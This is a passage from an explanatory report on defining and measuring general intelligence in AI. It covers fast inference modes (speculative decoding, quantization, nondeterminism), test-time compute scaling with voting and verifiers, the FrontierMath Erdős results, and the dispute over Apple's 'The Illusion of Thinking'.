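Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, since it also relies on shortest programs. He offers it as a useful guide and says that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, welcomes the definition but questions whether efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee breadth, because the formula averages over whatever range of tasks someone has chosen, and a system could be extremely efficient within a narrow range. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022), however, argues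 that a system with more of this efficiency is also more general, because it can pick up a wider range of skills.

Like the definition in Goertzel's book, the formula does not account for forgetting. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, so the office assistant's nightly memory loss would not lower its score. He notes that one could extend the formula to lifelong learning.

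### Adaptation with limited resources

Neither formula accounts for how much computation a system uses. AIXI considers every possible future before each action, which no physical machine could do, and Chollet's formula gives a system that searches for a week the same credit as one that answers at once. The AI researcher Pei Wang makes limits central to his definition of intelligence, which is the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in Fletcher and Khan, 2026). Such a system has to act without knowing everything it needs or having time to consider every option. Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* also cites a related 2024 definition by Xu, which describes AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain principles.

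On this view, a calculator isn't intelligent, because it already has a complete method for every sum it accepts. AIXI isn't either, because it has unlimited computation. The office assistant counts as intelligent only within a single day.

Legg and Hutter, who quote an earlier version of Wang's definition, consider its mention of limited resources either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that if every real system has limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

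Wang's definition requires a system to work with limited resources, but it doesn't rank systems by how little they use. The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but not against Wang's definition. The objection about powerful computers is harder to answer, and whether it matters depends on the purpose. A shared limit on time and computation is useful for comparing real systems, whether or not it belongs in the definition of intelligence.

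Michael Timothy Bennett, who also understands intelligence as adaptation, describes AGI as an artificial scientist. Scientists have to decide which questions are worth asking, choose experiments they have the resources to run, and change their minds when the results show they were wrong. Benchmarks leave out much of this work because they usually set the question and score the response against a fixed answer key. But Bennett's description is a demanding standard, since most people are not scientists and few would deny that they have general intelligence.

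### Whether there is a single thing to measure

All these definitions assume that "general intelligence" is something a system can have more or less of. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects that human intelligence is specialised, which would make "general" a poor description of the human level.

Chollet accepts the premise and gives examples. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and practically helpless in four. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be good swimmers, so a statistician could extract a general fitness factor from athletes' results, but even the fittest person can't survive on Venus.

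He still considers general intelligence a meaningful idea. Human bodies adapted to the savanna can also climb Everest, and human minds can learn algebra even though they never evolved for it. He proposes using "general" for this kind of breadth, measured over the tasks that matter to people, and treating it as a matter of degree. This rules out the universal scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. A system could also match people across the whole range of human tasks and still be specialised relative to a wider range. Matching people across the human range is enough for most claims about AGI, because they concern human work and abilities.

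In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose to stop using intelligence as a yardstick. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests. "Generality" means that a system should do well on a broad range of tasks, "stability" that some fixed set of tasks can represent that range, and "realism" that one underlying property explains the results. They keep only generality. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains for all three sports, one trains only for the first two, and one looks for a general "athletic intelligence"; only the first engineer succeeds. This shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in an underlying property, but it isn't evidence against one, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the third engineer fails.

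They also compare models' ARC-AGI scores with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and find that the model with the higher ARC-AGI score isn't necessarily the more popular one. This is a reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC-AGI score, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

In place of intelligence they would measure how a system's success changes with the difficulty of tasks. Two systems can have the same average although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy ones. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, they define

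spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and generality = 1/spread

A system that succeeds mainly on easier tasks and fails abruptly beyond some difficulty has a small spread and therefore high generality. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing above it has a generality of 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of 0.11, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. Generality in this sense describes how predictable a system's failures are, so measuring how much the system can do requires a separate figure.

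Chollet's objection also applies to broad performance, because a developer with enough data could train a system to be skilled at a thousand tasks, not just one. Dhar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for a fresh, representative sample of tasks at each evaluation. But someone still has to decide what the sample should represent, and that choice can change a ranking, just as the choice of reference machine can.

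### What a benchmark would have to record

Each definition asks for information that a single percentage leaves out:

| Definition | What to record besides the score |
| --- | --- |
| Universal intelligence | How testers generated the environments, the length of each one's program, the language used, and the reward in every round |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | What the system knew at the start, what practice it had, how far the test differs from the practice, and the score after each amount of practice |
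| Adaptation | The time, memory and computation available, what changed during the test, and how performance recovered |
| Generality in Dhar and colleagues' sense | The pool of tasks, how testers sampled it, and the success rate at each level of difficulty |

Some evidence of how a system learns is easy to collect. A tester could invent a new notation for counting problems and test a model on fresh problems after one, five and ten worked examples. This would distinguish two models that both reach 90% after ten examples if one had already reached it after two. To test adaptation, the tester could change a rule of the notation halfway through and count how many problems each model needs to recover its accuracy.

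Time and computation are also easy to log. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* gives every task a budget, which might limit computing time, calls to a model or human help. It also proposes tracking how fast a system's score rises as the system improves itself. This rate would distinguish a system that is still learning from one that has stopped, even if both have the same score today.

Prior knowledge is the hardest item to record. For a language model, it includes whatever the training data contained about similar tasks, and outsiders can seldom inspect that data. Chollet's formula counts the training data in the denominator whether it is classed as prior knowledge or as experience. A new notation makes it less likely that the model has seen the exact problems, but it doesn't remove what the model already knows about counting. The learning curve therefore shows how quickly a model picks up the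 notation given its prior knowledge, and two models with the same curve may have started with very different amounts of knowledge.

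## Whether faster inference changes the answer

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a service that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. At the top speed, generating 40,000 tokens of reasoning would take 53 seconds instead of about 12 minutes.

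Whether the answer also changes depends on where the speed comes from. If the hardware does the same calculation faster, the answers should be as good as before. If the developer has simplified the calculation or substituted a smaller model, the answers may be worse. Someone who spends the 11 minutes saved on further attempts may get a better answer, even though the model hasn't improved.

### The same tokens sooner

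A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the text so far and on its weights, the numbers set by training, not on how long the calculation takes. If a model has a 70% chance of getting 266 on the counting problem from the first section, it has the same chance on a chip that is ten times as fast. Single runs vary, but the distribution of answers stays the same, as does the expected score on a test without a time limit.

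Moving a model's weights often slows it down more than the arithmetic does. Cerebras (2026), the chip maker that runs Ultrafast, explains that ordinary AI processors keep the weights in separate memory chips and must fetch them again for every token. Cerebras makes one processor out of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 cores. Sol is too big for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. This design doesn't require leaving out any of the calculation.

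### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding is another way to reduce memory reads. *Overcoming Joint Intractability with Lossless Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (2026) credits the standard version to Leviathan and colleagues (2023). A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking is faster than writing because the large model already has the proposed text and can compute its probabilities for every position at once.

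For each possible token, let q be the draft model's probability and p the large model's. The procedure at each position is:

1. Draw a token from the draft model.
2. Keep it with probability min(1, p/q). A token that the large model considers at least as likely as the draft model does always stays.
3. Otherwise, discard it and everything drafted after it. Draw a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is max(p − q, 0) for each token, scaled so that the values add up to 1.

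Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no", with q = (0.7, 0.3) and p = (0.5, 0.5):

| | "yes" | "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft model's probability, q | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Large model's probability, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of keeping a proposal, min(1, p/q) | 5/7 | 1 |
| Proposed and kept | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Leftover, max(p − q, 0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Leftover after scaling | 0 | 1 |
| Added by redrawing | 0 | 0.2 |
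| Final probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The draft model proposes "yes" too often. The procedure rejects two sevenths of those proposals, or 0.2 of all cases, and replaces each with "no", so the output has exactly the large model's distribution.

*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) gives the general proof. The draft model proposes a token and the procedure keeps it with probability q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). The total chance of a rejection equals the sum of the leftovers, so the scaling cancels and redrawing adds max(p − q, 0). The two terms add up to p. This holds for each token given the text before it, so it also holds for whole answers.

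A bad draft model therefore reduces only speed. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the acceptance rate as the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, which is 0.8 in the example. If each of four drafted tokens had that chance of being accepted, one pass of the large model would yield 3.4 tokens on average, including one it supplies itself. At a rate of 0.5, it would yield 1.9.

The guarantee requires the exact procedure. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a widely used variant that redraws from p after a rejection instead of from the leftover. In the example, half of the rejected 0.2 would then go back to "yes", and the output would be (0.6, 0.4), shifted toward the draft model's probabilities.

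### Shortcuts that can change the answer

Developers typically store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, known as quantization, leaves less data to move. According to *ReSET* (2026), recent Nvidia hardware has about four times the throughput at 4 bits that it has at 16. But 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, even if each small group of weights has its own scale. The rounding slightly shifts the model's probabilities, and the errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

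How much rounding lowers scores depends on the task and on how far the rounding goes. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports results for a small reasoning model on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The model solved 45.6% of the problems at 16 bits, the same share when one method rounded it to 4 bits, and 30.0% when that method rounded it to 3 bits. On GSM8K, a set of much easier word problems, the 3-bit version lost only one point. Its AIME answers were also about a third longer, which uses up some of the time saved. The 4-bit version gained eight points on a set of science questions, probably by chance.

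Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when rounded to 4 bits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that this rounding lowered scores by 0.6 points for the version with 375 billion weights and by 1.1 points for the one with 32 billion. It cautions that these benchmarks use short texts and don't establish accuracy on very long ones. Training can also make up for the loss. In *ReQAT* (2026), a model scored at best 65.5% on AIME after extra training at 16 bits. Rounding it to 4 bits then lowered its score to 57.7% or less. When the extra training took the rounding into account, the 4-bit model reached 68.0%.

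A developer who runs only one kind of test on a rounded model can miss the damage. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a small Llama model lost 3.8 points on GSM8K when rounded to 4 bits, but only 1.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With 200 questions per test, the difference between the losses could easily be chance, and the paper warns against generalising from one model.

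Switching to a smaller model is a bigger change. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes Spark as a smaller version of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that produces more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI's documentation page *Speed* calls it "less-capable". *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and the Cerebras Inference Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a score of about 58% for Spark on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 77% for the full model. Vaughan takes the lower figure from someone else's analysis, and it isn't clear who ran the test, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

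Users can't always tell which version of a model they are getting. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, warns that some providers may serve models at lower precision without saying so. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found that their AIME 2025 scores differed by up to 9.5 points. Noise alone could explain that gap, even if no service degraded the model. Among 19 equally good services, the best and worst scores would typically differ by almost four times the standard deviation of the noise, so a standard deviation of 2.6 points would be enough.

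### Why identical requests can get different answers

Much of that noise comes from random sampling, which a user can switch off. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, identical requests often get different answers.

The underlying cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. The order of addition can therefore change a sum, and a model adds a huge number of terms for every token.

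Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the varying order to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the chip's cores busy, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but when the lab repeated the same multiplication of large matrices 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last bit. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text.

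The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the relevant programs with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

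This consistency makes inference slower, and most providers would rather have the speed. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new programs, which is 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported that another implementation was 34% slower on average.

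Saying "New York City" instead of "Queens" does no harm, but small changes can matter more when a model is reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change a reasoning model's accuracy. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing the serving software often shifts a benchmark score by several points. This rarely changed the ranking of the models tested, because most of their scores differed by more than that.

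This makes it harder to tell whether a faster version is worse. Two versions can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many items, if as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) therefore counts how many answers change when the precision is reduced and compares that with how many change at the same precision, for example after restarting the server. If restarting changes 5% of the answers and rounding to 4 bits changes 6%, the rounding has had little effect.

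### The fast modes of 2026

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. It was 2.5 times as fast at six times the normal price, according to Willison's blog post *Claude* (2026), though the premium has since fallen. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, the mode runs the same model with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". In its guide for programmers, also titled *Fast mode*, Anthropic distinguishes this from lowering the effort level, which also speeds up the response but can change the answer.

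OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation lists speeds of up to 2.5 times the standard and contains no explicit promise about quality. Cerebras is more specific about Ultrafast, saying that Sol has the same weights, precision and reasoning settings on its chips as on OpenAI's standard service, and that the model hasn't been shrunk or quantized. If so, any remaining difference in output should come from details such as the order in which the chips add numbers.

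The published tests give only limited support for this. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that the model completed GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks, 5.6 times as fast "with no quality degradation". Two weeks later, Cerebras described the tasks used for that figure as a "quality-matched sample". If it chose tasks on which both versions had done equally well, the test measures the speedup but can't detect a loss of quality. Its other comparison, on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, was with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so it doesn't show whether the fast Sol is as good as the standard one.

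Apparently nobody outside these companies has published a careful check of any of the fast modes, though doing so is quite feasible with some work. Suppose that, by chance alone, 10% of questions come out right in one run and wrong in another. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half a percentage point would then take about 4,000 pairs of answers, or roughly 20 runs of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions in each mode. The claim that the fast modes use the same model is plausible, because there are ways to speed up a model without changing it, but until someone runs such a check, we have only the companies' word for it.

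### When speed improves the result

The same model can score higher on a timed benchmark if it runs faster. In one minute, Sol would produce about 3,200 tokens at the standard speed and 45,000 on Ultrafast. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, only the Ultrafast version will finish within that minute. A benchmark with a time limit therefore measures the model and its hardware together.

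In other tasks the situation changes while the model is working. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. If a system needed 500 tokens to recognise an obstacle, a car moving at 100 km/h would travel about 260 metres before the system recognised it if the system generated 54 tokens per second, and about 19 metres if it generated 750. OpenAI's examples include engineers who use Ultrafast to read logs during an outage, while the evidence is still changing. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't measure how much better the engineers did.

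Faster inference also lets a model do more work in the same time. In an hour, it could finish four of the 12-minute answers from the start of this section, or 67 of the 53-second ones. The extra attempts help only if some succeed and someone can recognise which. OpenAI reports that its researchers used to launch a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning, and that this cycle is now shrinking to several rounds in a working day. Each round can then build on the results of the last.

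Generating tokens faster doesn't speed up the other parts of a task, such as running tools. Sol's 14-fold gain in token speed made GDP-Val tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If token speed did rise 14-fold on those tasks, the other parts took about 12% of the original time. In that case, even instant token generation would have made the tasks only about nine times as fast.

### Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

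An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence does not depend on its speed. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a century per move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second each. *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, 2010) proposes an "anytime" test that takes speed into account. The test starts with very simple environments and very short time limits, which grow as it goes on. The environments get more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. The tester can stop at any moment and have a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Quick agents have an advantage early on, but slow, able agents can show their ability later, when they have more time.

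In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence", which can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. In his example, a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He distinguishes this from "quality superintelligence", which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

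The distinction is useful for current models too, because more time doesn't solve every problem. Sol fails many SRE-Bench tasks even with four attempts, and on a faster chip it would only fail them sooner. But if a model can solve a problem in six hours of reasoning, running it six times faster lets it finish in one. To someone who has only an hour, that looks the same as a gain in ability.

Burnell and colleagues accept that processing speed is partly cognitive, because how fast someone solves a problem depends on their strategy and on how readily they connect it to what they know. Since hardware also affects speed, Burnell and colleagues report it separately from their ten faculties and recommend measuring response times across all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 of their 100 points. This makes sense for people, who can't switch to faster hardware, but Sol might gain points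 towards AGI by moving to Cerebras's chips, with its weights unchanged.

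## Whether more compute at answer time improves the answer

A faster chip lets a model do more work on the same question in the same time. This extra inference compute, the computation used to produce an answer, can raise a score from near zero to near the maximum, but in some cases it lowers the score.

A model can use extra compute to write a longer chain of reasoning. It can also attempt the question many times from scratch, and the harness then picks one of the answers. Or it can search by proposing a few possible next steps, scoring them with a second model and continuing from the most promising one. A long agent run combines all three methods.

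*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with a vote among separate attempts on a set of mathematics problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy. But separate attempts can run in parallel and reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times as fast, so the better method can depend on how soon the answer is needed.

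### Many attempts at one problem

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts (k = 50) succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

Scores on a whole benchmark rise more slowly, because the items differ in difficulty. Here is a test with equal numbers of items that a model solves 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time:

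| Attempts | Items with p = 10% | Items with p = 1% | Items with p = 0.1% | Whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 21 to 33 points. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports many curves like this, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000 on MATH, a set of mathematics word problems. But on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, every model in the Pythia family still scored zero after 10,000 attempts. Repeated attempts don't help if the chance of success on a single attempt is zero, and they help very little if it is extremely small.

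Researchers call this kind of score pass@k. Brown and colleagues estimate it by running N attempts at a problem, counting the c correct ones, and working out how many selections of k attempts would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With three correct answers in ten runs, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

### Choosing an answer by vote

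Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. A harness without the answer key has to choose one answer, and the simplest method is to take the most common one.

Taking the most common answer from many attempts can correct random slips, but not a mistake the model makes more often than it gets the right answer. On the counting problem from the first section, a model might give the correct answer, 266, with probability 0.3 and answer 299 with probability 0.4 because it often forgets the last correction. The rest of its answers are spread over many other numbers. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is right less than 0.01% of the time. If the two probabilities were swapped, a vote among 1,000 attempts would almost certainly be right.

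Voting among a model's answers stops helping fairly soon as the number of attempts grows. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by a small Llama 3 model on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, accuracy when choosing one answer by vote, or with a model trained to score answers, rose from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. Some of the 98.44% may be lucky guesses, since a short numerical answer is easy to guess in 10,000 attempts.

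### Choosing with an imperfect verifier

A verifier is anything that checks a proposed answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. The harness can keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, every problem with at least one correct attempt would count as solved, but most verifiers accept some wrong answers.

If a model is right in 10% of attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts the verifier accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so about 69% of accepted answers are right. After 20 attempts, there is a 96% chance that the verifier has accepted at least one answer, but the first accepted answer is still right only 69% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept only about 0.6% of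 wrong answers.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The study used HumanEval's standard tests as the verifier, then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. In many cases, a weaker model could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

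The limit is tighter on hard problems. If the model is right in only 1% of attempts, only 17% of the answers the same verifier accepts are right. On a full benchmark, the verifier accepts answers to the easy problems early and later attempts go to the hard ones, so errors accumulate. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that if a bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if compute is free. If bugs do less harm, many more attempts could be worthwhile for some models.

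*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a stronger model's wrong answers pass a fixed check more often than a weaker model's. The stronger model's accepted answers can still be more reliable. If it is right 80% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, about 98% of its accepted answers are right. The paper also warns that adding more language models as judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges miss the same errors.

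### From repeated attempts to o3

In July 2024, Brown and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. With five attempts per issue, the model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt per issue for $51. But the 56% assumes that the benchmark's grading tests are available for picking out a correct attempt, and a programmer facing a new bug may not have any such tests.

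A month later, Snell and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024). They chose how to spend compute based on each problem's difficulty, which was more than four times as efficient as drawing many answers and keeping the best. With equal compute, a small model could also beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time.

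OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, moved much of this work inside the model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make good use of long reasoning. In the chart that came with the launch, accuracy on AIME rose from around 20% to around 80% as inference compute grew a hundredfold, according to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

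In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, o1's successor, on ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of compute. With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%, which roughly halved the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. At the same price per token, the higher-compute run cost roughly $3,400 per puzzle, and ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates about tenfold.

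### FrontierMath Erdős

The effect of extra spending is clearest on a test with a nearly perfect verifier. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes one with 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program then checks every step.

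Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. An attempt is a long agent run in which the model can test ideas, consult old papers and revise its proof. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A pricing accident made it possible to compare this run's score at several levels of spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs using Sol's, which are about half as high. As a result, Astra could spend at least $545 per conjecture. It had solved none with $200 spent on each, two by $250 and a third at $405, and it solved no more before reaching the spending limit. Adamczewski and Bloom left the third out of the score because it cost more than $300.

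They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts Astra solved 5 of the 68:

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The extra $200,000 produced three more solutions at about $67,000 each, compared with $10,000 each for the first two. The $67,000 figure is somewhat too high, because part of the money went into solving the same conjectures again.

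Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 of these attempts failed. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, eight or nine would typically have succeeded. A few more attempts at these budgets would therefore not have solved most of these problems. Astra's benchmark score remains 3%, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the 5 of 68 is not a benchmark score, because budgets, setups and numbers of attempts varied.

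Some failures may come from the difficulty of writing the proof in Lean rather than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. More of the problems could evidently be solved than Astra's attempts for Epoch had suggested, but the outside solutions didn't follow the $300 limit, so they don't show how the score would change with further spending.

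### When longer reasoning hurts

Extra reasoning can also lead a model away from an answer it already had. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions with irrelevant probabilities or snippets of code added. For example, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without reasoning, but as its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five numerical distractions. The models' reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

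The figure for R1 comes from sorting five answers to the same question by length, so it doesn't show whether the extra length caused the drop. A model may write more when it is already failing to solve the question. When Gema and colleagues instead set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, R1's drop disappeared, but Opus 4's remained. OpenAI's o3 handled the numerical distractions well and did better with more reasoning when the distraction was code.

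Longer reasoning did not make answers worse on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Gema and colleagues designed their questions to provoke this effect, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use, and the models they tested date from 2025. But the results show that a developer can't assume the highest effort setting is best for every kind of question.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

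In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a more sweeping claim in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

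Shojaee and colleagues compared the same or closely related models with and without reasoning on puzzles of different sizes, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. Reasoning made little difference or worsened results on the smallest puzzles and helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models have a basic limit that more inference compute doesn't remove.

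Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, showed that the Apple group had clearly erred in marking models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which has no solution. Lawsen's objection that Tower of Hanoi solutions exceed the token limit is weaker, because accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, where the 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens at ten tokens per move. The solution for 13 disks, at about 82,000 tokens, does exceed the limit. Lawsen also argues that models choose to cut long lists short, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

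Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were right, though there were few trials. This shows that the models know the method, but not that they can carry it out for hundreds of moves without a program, which is what the Apple group had tested.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long answers on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that a shortage of tokens was not the main cause of failure on this puzzle.

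The results were different for River Crossing. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left out the impossible versions, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same two trips. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of moves, which the Apple group used to define where reasoning collapses, is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

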